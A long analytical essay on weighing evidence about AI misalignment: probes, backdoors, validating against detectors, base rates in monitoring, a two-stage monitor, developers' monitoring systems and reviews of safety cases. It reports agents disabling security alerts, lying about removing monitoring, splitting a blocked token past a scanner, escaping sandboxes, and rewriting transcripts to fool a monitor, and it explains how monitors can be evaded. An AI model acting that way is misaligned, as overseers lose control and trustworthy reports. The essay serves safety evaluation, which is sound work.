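Both rates depend on correctly labelled responses. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argued in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that researchers do not yet have enough examples they can confidently call deceptive or honest. The post *Misalignment classifiers* similarly argues that an agent that fails a test on purpose can leave the same record of actions as one that fails by mistake. Some cases are clearer, such as agents that tampered with the program scoring them and could later report that this broke the rules.

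Researchers can create more examples by telling a model to lie. But a probe trained on these may learn to detect when a model is following an instruction to lie, and a model concealing its own aims is not following one. As with the planted faults used to test audits, the catch rate on such examples may not carry over to natural concealment.

A probe's alarm may also fail to persuade anyone. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that convincing people to take costly action will probably require examples of bad behaviour. It also describes other uses for evidence from internals, including helping people understand why an action was bad. A developer could therefore use a probe to choose which transcripts to read carefully, even if nobody would cancel a release because of the probe alone.

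### Faults that no efficient inspection can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that an evaluator with complete access to a model can still fail to determine whether it is safe. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model respond differently to inputs carrying a secret mark. In one of the paper's constructions, the mark is a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Someone who can only send inputs to the model would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the tampered model differs from the original.

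Another construction defeats an inspector who can read the whole network and all its training data. The attacker chooses the random numbers that training starts from so that they contain a secret pattern, which looks random to anyone without the key. If a standard cryptographic assumption holds, no efficient method can tell the tampered model from an untampered one, so a clean inspection would have a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1.

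The theorem is narrower than its conclusion may suggest. It concerns backdoors that someone plants deliberately and keeps the key to, and the proof doesn't imply that ordinary training produces such faults by accident. The result about full inspection is for a simple type of network with a random first layer, which is very different from a language model. Further training may also remove a fault that nobody can detect. So the theorem rules out a universal guarantee based on inspection, and it matters most to a buyer who doubts the people who trained the model. Experiments are still needed to find out how often inspection works for accidental misalignment.

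### What to do after a failed test

When a model fails a test, its developer can discard it and train another, or keep it and train away the behaviour that the test found. MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, uses an analogy to explain why the choice matters. If you need a French speaker and ask strangers to translate a phrase until one of them can, that person probably speaks French. Now suppose you instead put up a poster offering a million pounds to the first person who comes to the next corner and says "I want a million pounds" in French. Passers-by who speak no French can ask ChatGPT for the phrase, so the winner is no more likely to speak French than anyone else in the street.

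In the running example, suppose a developer discards every model that fails the test and trains a new one from scratch until one passes. If the attempts are independent, the probability that the passing model is misaligned is 2.3%, however many attempts it took. Suppose instead that the developer uses the test in training, and that misaligned models learn to pass it 80% of the time while remaining misaligned. If benign models still pass 95% of the time, 80 misaligned models and 855 benign ones pass. The probability that a passing model is misaligned is then about 8.6%, slightly below the original 10%.

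The 2.3% also assumes that each candidate is an independent draw, which is true on MacDermott's street but may not be true of a training process. Suppose the developer's 10% is instead the chance that the process is faulty and makes every model misaligned. A flag on the first model would raise that chance to 64%. If a second model from the same process then passed, it would still have a 27% chance of being misaligned. Discarding a failed model can leave the original problem in place if the developer doesn't change how the next one is made.

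MacDermott also accepts that validation cannot make up for a low initial chance that a model is aligned. If only 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as the others, a model that passes has only about a 2% chance of being aligned.

Retraining the failed model can be worse or better than the 8.6% suggests, depending on how often it removes the fault. A flagged model has a 64% probability of being misaligned. If retraining corrects half of the misaligned models and teaches the other half to pass the test, a model that passes still has a 32% probability of being misaligned. If retraining corrects nearly all of them, it is a good idea, but the same test cannot confirm this because any uncorrected models would pass too.

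A developer therefore needs some tests that play no part in training. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy?*, a reply to MacDermott, points out that training already rewards many things that correlate with alignment, and that some measures are more useful in training while others are better kept out of it. This choice affects how well the developer can measure alignment afterwards. Redwood Research thinks even training against a detector can be useful for studying how to remove misalignment, particularly if the detector is robust.

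### How repeated testing wears out a test

A test can lose its value even if no model trains on it. Developers try different training recipes and keep the ones that produce better test results, which fits the recipes to the test. The table compares three invented recipes, each of which produces 1,000 models that take the better battery.

| Recipe | Misaligned models | Misaligned models that pass | Share of all models that pass | Probability that a passing model is misaligned |
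|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 20 | 87.5% | 2.3% |
| Makes misalignment half as common | 50 | 10 | 91.3% | 1.1% |
| Makes misalignment harder to detect | 100 | 80 | 93.5% | 8.6% |

The third recipe has the highest pass rate, so a developer who compared recipes by pass rate alone would choose it, even though its passing models are the most dangerous. Redwood Research similarly warns that selecting against the cheating for reward that developers observe may favour models that cheat in ways developers are less likely to notice.

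An experiment by Anthropic shows that repeated attempts with feedback can help a model evade a monitor. Mythos Preview rewrote transcripts of cheating that a training monitor reliably caught, trying to make them look innocent. With one attempt per transcript, none fell below the monitor's threshold for reporting a severe problem. With up to 50 attempts, and access to the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% did. Anthropic considers the second condition an unrealistically hard test of the monitor because it does not train models against it. However, a developer who repeatedly revises a training recipe after reading the monitor's reports would give the training process some of the same information, though much more slowly.

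Anthropic tries to limit this by keeping three sets of material apart. It reserves its audits and monitoring for finding problems. When they reveal one, staff build a simple test that reproduces it and use that test to judge possible remedies. The training data for the remedy comes from a third source that resembles neither the test nor the audits and monitoring. The company also says it has not corrected some behaviours, such as a model reporting suspected wrongdoing to outsiders, because it had not investigated their causes well enough to do so in a principled way.

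This arrangement slows the leak of information from tests into training but does not stop it, because the company still uses findings from the reserved material to decide what to try to fix. Anthropic rates the risk that Mythos Preview had overfitted its alignment tests as low. It had added training tasks, designed to differ from its evaluations, to discourage misbehaviour such as destructive workarounds and exceeding permissions. But its evaluations had not been the main source of the problem reports. Anthropic discovered the most worrying behaviour in early versions of the model when its own staff used it for complex work.

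## What monitoring in use adds

A company's own staff can find faults that its tests missed, because they use the model in situations that no tester planned. But nobody can review everything a widely used model does, so developers use automated monitors that alert a person when something looks wrong. These monitors mostly check whether a particular action is harmful, whereas a safety claim usually depends on whether the model is misaligned.

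### Why most alerts are false

Suppose one action in a million is harmful, and a monitor catches 99% of harmful actions and flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million actions, it will almost certainly flag the harmful one, along with about 10,000 harmless ones. Only about one alert in 10,000 is for a harmful action, even though the monitor classifies 99% of actions correctly.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about computer break-ins, crediting the idea behind it to earlier work by Matthews. Axelsson imagined a small office network that produces 100,000 events a day, two of which belong to break-ins. Even if a detector catches every break-in, its false-alarm rate has to be as low as 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, it raises 100 false alarms a day and only 2% of its alarms are real. The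 catch rate matters much less. With the false-alarm rate at 1 in 100,000, lowering the catch rate from 100% to 70% reduces the share of real alarms from 66% to 58%. Studies of power stations and paper mills suggested to Axelsson that most operators stop trusting a device before half its alarms are false.

The same arithmetic can make the absence of an alert seem like better evidence of a working monitor than it is. With the million-action figures, an unflagged action has about a 1 in 99 million chance of being harmful. If the monitor flagged 1% of actions at random, the chance would still be one in a million. A developer could therefore truthfully say that 99.9999% of unflagged actions are harmless, even if the monitor were no better than chance.

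A second check on the flagged actions removes most false alarms if its mistakes are independent of the first monitor's. With the same 99% and 1% rates, it would dismiss all but 100 of the 10,000 false alarms, and about one in 100 of the remaining alerts would be real. After a third independent check, about half would be real. However, each check also dismisses 1% of the harmful actions that reach it, so the three together would miss about 3% of harmful actions.

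But some harmless work, such as a security test the company has authorised, looks malicious to any reader. The last column of the table gives the figures if a tenth of the first monitor's false alarms are of this kind and no later check rules them out.

| Number of checks | False alarms per million actions, if independent | Share of alerts that are real, if independent | Share that are real, if a tenth of false alarms always get through |
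|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,000 |

In that case the third check is almost useless. A developer would gain more from a check that uses different information, such as the record of which tests the company had authorised.

### From an alert to a judgement about the model

An unconfirmed alert is almost no evidence that a model is misaligned. Suppose a misaligned model does harm once in a million actions and a benign one never does. If the monitor flags 1% of the benign model's actions and 1.0001% of the misaligned model's, each alert multiplies the odds of misalignment by about 1.0001.

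Once an investigator has confirmed that an action was harmful, its weight as evidence of misalignment depends on how often benign models do the same thing by accident. If misaligned models delete data without permission twice as often as benign ones, a confirmed deletion raises the probability of misalignment from 10% to 18%. If the model also lied about the deletion, and misaligned models do both 20 times as often as benign ones, the probability rises from 10% to 69%.

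Security staff have a similar problem when deciding whether a user is a hacker. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is wasteful when hackers are rare, while ignoring signals makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies for responding to signals. Waiting also makes sense for an AI model if a single act would do little damage and a pattern would be more informative, but less so if the first serious act could be catastrophic. Unlike a human user, a model may have thousands of copies at work at once. They share whatever disposition training gave them, so a confirmed act by one is evidence about all of them.

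Two cases that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 show how the details of an act can affect whether it seems innocent. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*, an employee told an agent not to send any messages about its task, and the agent used this as a reason to turn off automatic alerts to the security team. Another agent removed the monitoring system while moving a program, then falsely told the user that it had not. A benign model might take an instruction too literally, as in the first case, but the false report in the second is harder to explain as an innocent mistake. Ghaffary (2026), in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, reports that OpenAI did not yet have a satisfying explanation and was assessing whether the cases were part of a wider tendency to avoid monitoring.

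### A monitor that weighs the whole run

Some harmful behaviour is visible only across several actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to its problem. When a scanner blocked it for using an authentication token, it split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program ran. Each step could look acceptable by itself. In response, OpenAI built a monitor that follows everything an agent does on a task and can pause the work and alert the user.

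Judging whole runs also reduces the base-rate problem. If one action in a million is harmful, runs are 1,000 actions long, and each harmful action occurs in a different run, then one run in 1,000 contains harm. If a monitor caught 99% of those runs and flagged 1% of the others, roughly one alert in 11 would be correct. But those rates are harder to achieve on a run than on a single action, because a monitor that reads a long record all at once may overlook the few lines that show the harm.

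Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stress Testing Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Against Covert Misalignment*, propose a monitor that reads each run at both scales. A language model first looks at the run as a whole, for signs such as a drifting goal or activity that continues after the task is finished. It gives a plausibility *r* that the agent is malicious. It then examines selected passages and gives each one two scores, for how probable the passage would be from a malicious agent and from a benign one. The monitor combines them by Bayes' rule:

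odds that the run is malicious = *r*/(1 − *r*) × the product of the passages' likelihood ratios

For example, suppose *r* is 0.3, and the monitor estimates that a malicious agent is three times as likely as a benign one to produce one passage, twice as likely to produce another, and equally likely to produce a third. The odds that the agent is malicious are then 0.43 × 3 × 2 × 1, or about 2.6, which gives a probability of 72%.

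Formally, the monitor starts every run at even odds and treats *r*, its judgement of the whole run, as a likelihood ratio like the others. In effect, *r* works like a prior for the passages.

The researchers tested the monitor on runs in which agents carried out a hidden harmful task alongside an ordinary one. They used four agents and 41 pairs of tasks. They measured AUC, the probability that a monitor rates a randomly chosen malicious run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen benign one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Leading commercial models that read each run once averaged 0.26, so they usually rated the malicious runs as less suspicious than the benign ones. The two-stage monitor scored 0.91 and caught 74% of malicious runs at a 5% false-alarm rate.

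Three other designs improved on a single reading but did less well than the two-stage monitor. One worked through the run in order and carried its findings forward, one summarised segments separately, and one combined the two approaches. At the same 5% limit, the design that worked in order caught none of the malicious runs on one of the two benchmarks. The two-stage method also helped less capable models:

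| Model used as monitor | AUC, single reading | AUC, two-stage | Caught at 5% false alarms, single reading | Caught at 5% false alarms, two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.42 | 0.94 | 39% | 78% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.40 | 0.93 | 26% | 76% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.51 | 0.94 | 33% | 73% |

Most of the gain seems to come from looking at both scales rather than from Bayes' rule. When Huang and colleagues kept the two stages but asked for ordinary suspicion scores instead of likelihood ratios, they still got most of the improvement. The full method added 2.0% to the AUC and 8.8% to the catch rate. It took about 18 seconds per run, compared with 8 for a single reading.

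### Whether the monitor's probabilities mean what they say

The monitor's final score is the probability that a run is malicious, assuming that half of all runs are. If only one run in 1,000 is malicious, a score of 90% corresponds to a probability of about 0.9%.

The monitor's likelihoods may also be wrong. They are calibrated if passages rated three times as likely from a malicious agent as from a benign one occur three times as often in malicious runs as in benign ones. A good AUC does not show that they are calibrated, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Doubling every log ratio would make the likelihood ratios far more extreme without changing the AUC. The paper's main comparisons have no error bars.

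There is reason to expect monitors to make systematic mistakes. Anthropic has warned, according to Business Standard, that language models used as judges may overlook harmful information or favour models from the same company. They may also rate a harmful answer as safe because it includes a warning. A monitor with such a bias could rate an agent as unlikely to be malicious because it politely explains why it is copying a password file.

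Multiplying the ratios is also valid only if the passages are independent, both given that the agent is malicious and given that it is benign. Suppose an agent opens a file of passwords and five selected passages refer to it. If each has a ratio of 3, multiplying them increases the odds by a factor of 243, which raises a probability of 50% to 99.6%. But if all five repeat the same fact, the correct factor is 3 and the probability is 75%. The monitor may count that fact again when it judges the whole run. Huang and colleagues tell the model to ignore details at that stage, and they acknowledge that independence is an assumption.

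A developer can avoid relying on these stated probabilities by treating the monitor as a test that either flags a run or does not. A catch rate of 74% and a false-alarm rate of 5% give a likelihood ratio of about 15 for a flag and 0.27 for no flag, whether or not the scores are calibrated. If one run in 1,000 is malicious, a flagged run has about a 1.5% chance of being malicious. Flags can help the developer decide which runs to investigate, but the monitor would raise about 50,000 false alarms per million runs. The measured rates apply only to runs like those in the experiment.

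### What silence is worth

Developers often have no confirmed harm to report, and may offer that silence as evidence of safety. Let *n* be the number of actions, *h* the rate at which a misaligned model would do harm, and *c* the share of harmful actions that the monitor would catch and an investigator would confirm. If harmful actions occur independently, then

probability of silence if the model is misaligned ≈ e^(−*nhc*)

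If a misaligned model did harm once in a million actions and monitoring caught half of its harmful actions, ten million actions would produce five confirmed alerts on average. The chance of none would be e^(−5), or 0.7%. A benign model that never does such harm would produce no confirmed alerts, so the likelihood ratio is 0.007. Seeing no confirmed alerts would therefore lower the probability of misalignment from 10% to about 0.07%. This is much stronger evidence than a clean result from the better battery.

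The strength depends on the assumed harm rate, which nobody knows. The table keeps the ten million actions and the 50% catch rate.

| How often a misaligned model does harm | Chance of no confirmed alert | Probability of misalignment afterwards (10% before) |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 1 million actions | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| Once in 10 million | 61% | 6.3% |
| Once in 100 million | 95% | 9.6% |
| Once in 1 billion | 99.5% | 9.95% |
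| Only at an opportunity that has not arisen | 100% | 10% |

In the running example, 855 benign models and 20 misaligned ones pass the better battery. Of the 20, seven are openly misaligned or task-fixated, three misbehave in rare or long-running situations, and ten are concealing or of an unknown kind. Suppose that in use, the seven would do harm once in a million actions, the three once in ten million, and the ten would wait. After each model had taken ten million actions without detected harm, about 12 misaligned models would remain on average, including all ten that are waiting. The probability that a remaining model is misaligned would fall from 2.3% to 1.4%, and another ten million such actions would lower it only to 1.3%.

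If a model waits for an opportunity to misbehave, the number of opportunities it has had matters more than the number of actions it has taken. Ten million actions by agents that never had access to the monitoring system are no evidence of what they would do with that access. A developer could learn something about that risk by counting how often agents had access and how often they left the system alone.

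A lack of alerts also means little if the monitor is off. The July attack on Hugging Face began in evaluations where, as OpenAI acknowledged, its misalignment monitors were not running. If a monitor covers half of a model's work and catches half of the harm there, *c* is 25%, provided that harm is equally common in both halves. A model that can detect which half is unmonitored could bring *c* close to zero by causing harm almost only in that half. Developers can check for a disabled monitor by staging harmful actions and seeing whether the alerts arrive, but this would not show whether the monitor recognises kinds of harm they didn't think to stage.

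In July, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention by its long-running model, which it had paused and then redeployed with new safeguards several weeks earlier. This is fair evidence that the frequent failures that led to the pause have not returned, since those appeared during limited use. It is little evidence about rarer failures, because OpenAI gave neither the number of actions nor the monitor's catch rate. The company had also replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low in severity. One of these was an attempt to kill every process the model had permission to stop, which failed only because the command timed out.

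### What developers have published

By the autumn, OpenAI had a much larger system, which it described on 29 October in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). It has four automated layers before a person responds. The first uses probes of the model's internal activity, which OpenAI sets to catch as much as possible even if that causes false alarms. A reviewing model then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent can examine the wider record and run code to check what happened. For sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert someone.

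This applies the base-rate arithmetic by running checks that take little effort on everything and more demanding ones on the few cases that remain. Mistakes in the two middle layers are unlikely to be independent, because both rely on an account that the agent partly wrote. The network logs should be more independent, because they record a connection even if the agent misdescribes it, unless the agent can also alter them.

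OpenAI also assesses a model's actions separately from the model itself. Security investigators look for incidents that need someone to intervene, such as an escape from a sealed environment, while alignment investigators look for behaviour worth studying.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* adds that a random 5% of the activity that the probes do not flag also goes to the reviewer. The most advanced training runs and OpenAI's internal use of its coding tool skip the probes and go straight to review. Random sampling can reveal what the probes miss. If they missed 20 serious acts, the sample would contain one on average. But a sample containing none would still be compatible with as many as 58 missed acts at the usual 95% confidence level. Any estimate from the sample also counts only the acts that the reviewer recognises.

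The published results are mostly about how quickly monitors detect a problem. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the July attack with its new monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face in the original attack. In September, the monitors flagged a real escape to the internet within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

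The September case is better evidence than the replay, because OpenAI designed the new system after studying the July attack, and the recorded agents in the replay could not react to it. OpenAI also ran the replay itself, without a published independent check. But one detection in one known escape is compatible with a catch rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100%, and an escape that every monitor missed might not be known. Without a catch rate and a false-alarm rate for current work, outsiders cannot calculate how strongly a month without alarms suggests that no escape occurred.

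In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company monitors its most advanced models in most internal and external settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools. This closes the monitoring gap in which the July attack began and increases the share of harm that a monitor could catch.

Monitoring can also show whether test results carry over to real work. In Hsu and Arnesen's study, models respected warnings less often in the test than in real work, but OpenAI notes that models that did better in one also tended to do better in the other. This supports using the test to compare models, but not to predict how often a given model will misbehave.

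The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is more open about what its monitor might miss. To count attempts to cheat in its evaluations, it revised a monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then used examples that people had found by hand to estimate how many attempts the monitor missed. AISI treats the counts as lower bounds, which is sensible because cheating that people notice is probably easier for a monitor to notice too.

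Any measured catch rate may also go out of date quickly. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how the means of overseeing AI systems might erode. Jordan Taylor personally thought at the time that AI systems that deliberately did bad things could usually be caught, though perhaps only because the problem was still easy. By December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several properties that monitors rely on were getting weaker in the institute's tests of unreleased models. The technical report behind the warning, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says that some were weakening faster than the institute had expected.

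A long period without confirmed alerts is less reassuring if the monitor's catch rate has fallen. Suppose the rate drops from 50% to 25% halfway through the ten million actions. A misaligned model that does harm once in a million actions would then have a 2.4% chance of producing no confirmed alert, more than three times the original 0.7%. A developer who still used the 50% measured at the start would calculate 0.7%, and would not see the error in a record with no alerts.

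## Combining different kinds of evidence into one argument

By the time a model is ready for release, its developer may have clean test results, an audit, probe readings and months of monitoring records. Each supports a different part of the claim that the model is safe, but may not be strong enough alone. The developer can combine them in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers in safety-critical industries wrote safety cases before anyone applied them to AI.

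### How confidence passes from evidence to the top claim

A safety case starts with a top claim, such as "deploying this model poses no unacceptable cyber risk". The developer breaks it into sub-claims that together imply it, and keeps breaking those down until each of the lowest claims is supported by a piece of evidence. The developer also has to explain at every step why the lower claims are enough to support the one above. For example, a developer who cites a model's failure on hacking tests to show that it cannot break into a bank has to argue that the tests resemble breaking into a bank.

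Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, used Assurance 2.0, a method from the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, to calculate how confidence in supporting claims carries up through part of such an argument. In their example, a developer claims that it could detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. Monitoring has to detect the attack within one day, staff have to revise the safety case within another five, and someone has to switch the model off within one more. The argument has seven components, made up of these three sub-claims and four reasons that link the parts, and all seven have to hold.

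If the doubts about an argument's components are independent, confidence in the whole argument is the product of the confidences in its components. Barrett and colleagues used invented confidences of 60%, 90% and 80% in the three sub-claims, allowed for some doubt about the links, and calculated an overall confidence of about 20%. To reach 95%, the developer would need to be 99.3% confident in each of the seven components. They expect this to be extremely difficult, and the seven components are only a fragment of a full safety case.

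An assessor who does not know how the doubts are related can add them up instead:

confidence in the whole ≥ 1 − (sum of the doubts about the parts)

This lower limit holds however the doubts are related. Confidence in the whole argument equals the limit when no two doubts can be true together. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly say that this happens when the doubts are independent. In their example, the doubts add up to more than 100%, so the rule guarantees no minimum confidence.

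Suppose a safety case needs ten sub-claims and the developer is 95% confident in each. If the sub-claims are independent, the probability that all ten hold is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If only one can fail at a time, the ten 5% chances of failure add up to 50%, so the probability that all ten hold is 50%. If they can only fail together, perhaps because they all depend on the same log files being accurate, the probability is 95%.

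| Confidence in each of ten sub-claims | All ten hold, if doubts never coincide | If doubts are independent | If doubts always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 35% | 90% |
| 95% | 50% | 60% | 95% |
| 99% | 90% | 90% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 99% | 99.9% |

These are probabilities that all of the argument's premises are true. The model could still be safe if a premise were false, but the developer would need another argument to show it.

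Confidence in an argument also differs from any probability stated in its conclusion. Barrett and colleagues compare this confidence to the record of a weather forecaster whose predictions of sunshine are right 19 times out of 20. Suppose a developer is 95% confident that a model has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing serious harm, and the chance would be 1 in 100 if the argument were wrong. The overall chance is then up to 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 1 in 1,700. Most of that risk comes from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong, so making the stated bound ten times lower would reduce the overall chance only slightly.

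A developer can gain confidence in a claim by finding two separate arguments for it, either of which would be enough. If the developer is 90% confident in each argument and the doubts about them are independent, there is a 99% chance that at least one holds. But if both arguments assume that the model performed as well as it could in the tests, and there is a 5% chance that it did not, the chance that at least one holds cannot exceed 95%. Shared doubts therefore weaken a pair of alternative arguments, although they can strengthen a single argument whose parts must all hold.

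### When likelihood ratios can be multiplied

The same problem arises when an assessor combines evidence by Bayes' rule. For two results, E₁ and E₂, the correct likelihood ratio is

P(E₁ | misaligned) / P(E₁ | benign) × P(E₂ | misaligned, E₁) / P(E₂ | benign, E₁)

The second fraction describes models that have already produced the first result. An assessor can replace it with the second test's ordinary likelihood ratio only if passing the first test makes a model no more likely to pass the second, both among misaligned models and among benign ones.

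In the running example, nearly all the concealing models pass the better battery, so a clean result on a second battery has a ratio of about 0.54, not 0.21. Two tests that the same concealing model would pass are not two pieces of evidence about whether the model is concealing, even if different teams wrote them.

Two batteries can also raise false alarms on the same 5% of benign models, perhaps because those models have an odd writing style. A second flag then cannot raise the odds of misalignment beyond what the first did. The combined likelihood ratio is at most 16, whereas multiplying the two ratios would give 256.

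### Ability, opportunity and motive

Different kinds of evidence are less likely to all fail for the same reason. Delaney and colleagues treat means, motive and opportunity as all necessary for a misbehaving model to cause serious harm. A developer could therefore argue that a model is safe by showing that any one of the three is missing, or by combining weaker evidence about all three.

In the running example, 875 models pass the better battery, and 20 of them are misaligned. Suppose that 30% of misaligned models can cause a certain serious harm, and that the setting gives each of those models a one in five chance of doing so. If this ability is unrelated to passing the battery, about six of the 20 have it. The chance that a model which passed will cause the harm is then 6/875 × 0.2, or about 0.14%. This is much lower than the 2.3% chance that it is misaligned, even though neither the evidence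 about ability nor the evidence about opportunity is strong.

But ability probably does affect which models pass, because concealment takes skill. If all ten of the concealing or unknown models that pass are able to cause the harm, about 12 of the 20 misaligned models can cause it, and the chance roughly doubles to 0.27%. Ability can also create opportunity. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated, and less capable agents might have stayed isolated.

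A behavioural test and a sealed network are less likely to fail for the same reason than two behavioural tests are. A model that passes every behavioural test by recognising that it is being tested would still have to escape the network. Evidence about the network is most useful when people try to break out of it themselves, because the results then don't depend on the model's cooperation.

### DeepMind's argument that a model could not scheme

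In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. If they are right, developers can rule out this harm without knowing whether the model has such aims.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes the argument as having two branches. The first is that a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, which is knowledge of its own circumstances and the ability to use that knowledge. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these. The evidence for the second was that the model performed poorly on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

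DeepMind based the high standard for stealth on a comparison with employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has been enough to stop all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so an AI system under similar oversight would need similar skill to succeed.

The argument is meant to hold if the model lacks either ability, so it would be strong if errors in the two assessments were independent. An assessor who was 90% confident that the model lacked stealth and 90% confident that it lacked situational awareness would then put the chance that it had both at only 1%. But a model that deliberately failed tests would undermine both sets of results. DeepMind acknowledged this possibility, but the reviewers note that it took no steps to rule it out. They also consider the reasoning circular, because even a modestly strategic model would have a reason to fail tests for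 strategic awareness.

### What the external reviewers found

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They first read it separately, to avoid influencing one another, and then tried to show that the model was not safe to deploy. They checked the logic of each step, listed possible routes to severe harm, weighed the test results and wrote three counter-arguments. DeepMind clarified its top claim before the project began and was able to comment on a draft, but otherwise had little involvement.

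The reviewers had trouble establishing what the case covered. The case did not define severe harm, so they chose their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had relied on the case when it decided to deploy the model.

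They also looked for counter-examples to the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. Neither incident required exceptional stealth, because ordinary controls let the change through.

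CrowdStrike is the better example, since Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own threshold. Both were accidents, so they do not show how often a deliberate saboteur of ordinary skill would succeed. But they do show that ordinary oversight can fail to prevent severe harm, and a saboteur could try to make a change that looks like a mistake. In one of the reviewers' scenarios, a coding assistant alters a configuration file, a human approves the change, and a later surge in traffic brings down cloud services used by hospitals and airlines. The reviewers judged that stealth and situational awareness would help a model do this but were not necessary. Better evidence that Gemini lacked both abilities would therefore not rule out this scenario.

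The reviewers weighed each test result by asking how much more likely it would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. They found moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the stealth that would matter in deployment. Only two of the five stealth tests gave DeepMind's claim much support, one in which the model had to cover its tracks and one in which it had to evade a classifier.

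The reviewers reached a similar verdict on situational awareness, finding moderate confirmation of the narrow claim about the tasks and weak confirmation of the broad one. Nine of the eleven tasks required the model to realize that it could not finish without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted the eleven as roughly three distinct tests. If each failure is 0.7 times as likely from a model with situational awareness as from one without it, eleven independent failures would lower the probability of situational awareness from 50% to 2%, but three would lower it only to 26%.

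The reviewers did not publish likelihood ratios. They considered the necessary probabilities highly subjective and the tests too dependent on one another. They also thought the main disagreements were about whether the tests measured the right thing. The two members who did the weighing found the exercise valuable because it made them examine the evidence from several angles, but the outputs "were not directly useful". The team recommends the exercise if there is time for it.

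Some of the review's criticisms are about form, such as missing explanations of why a piece of evidence supports a claim. They hold the case to the rules of Assurance 2.0, which one of the reviewers helped create, though the case may have been only a research exercise. The counter-examples and the overlap between tests matter under any review method. The reviewers' concern about how long the case remains valid also matters, because developers are working to give models the planning skills and awareness of context that, according to the case, Gemini lacks.

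### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

Anthropic's reports draw on more kinds of evidence. Its report on Claude Mythos Preview covers experience with earlier models, monitoring of training, how people use the model, and whether it can reason without writing anything down. This evidence bears on the model's motive, opportunity and means, so a single failed test would not undermine the whole argument. Anthropic concluded that the overall risk was very low but higher than for previous models.

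Combining several lines of evidence also makes it easier to overstate one of them. Three days after publication, Anthropic clarified that its attempts to fool the monitoring system had tested only one key component. A reader of the first version might have applied the results to everything the monitoring was meant to catch.

Readers also depend on what a developer chooses to include. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) found Anthropic's August report moderately reassuring, provided the company had not left out the worst information without saying so. An external reviewer can check for some omissions. When METR reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026), it received five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR found the evidence generally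 clearly represented and accepted the overall rating, despite doubts about several subclaims.

METR disputed more of Anthropic's argument about automated research. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research, that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, and that the risk of catastrophe from automated research in any field was therefore very low. The main evidence for the first claim was a survey of 16 employees. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the survey's crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%.

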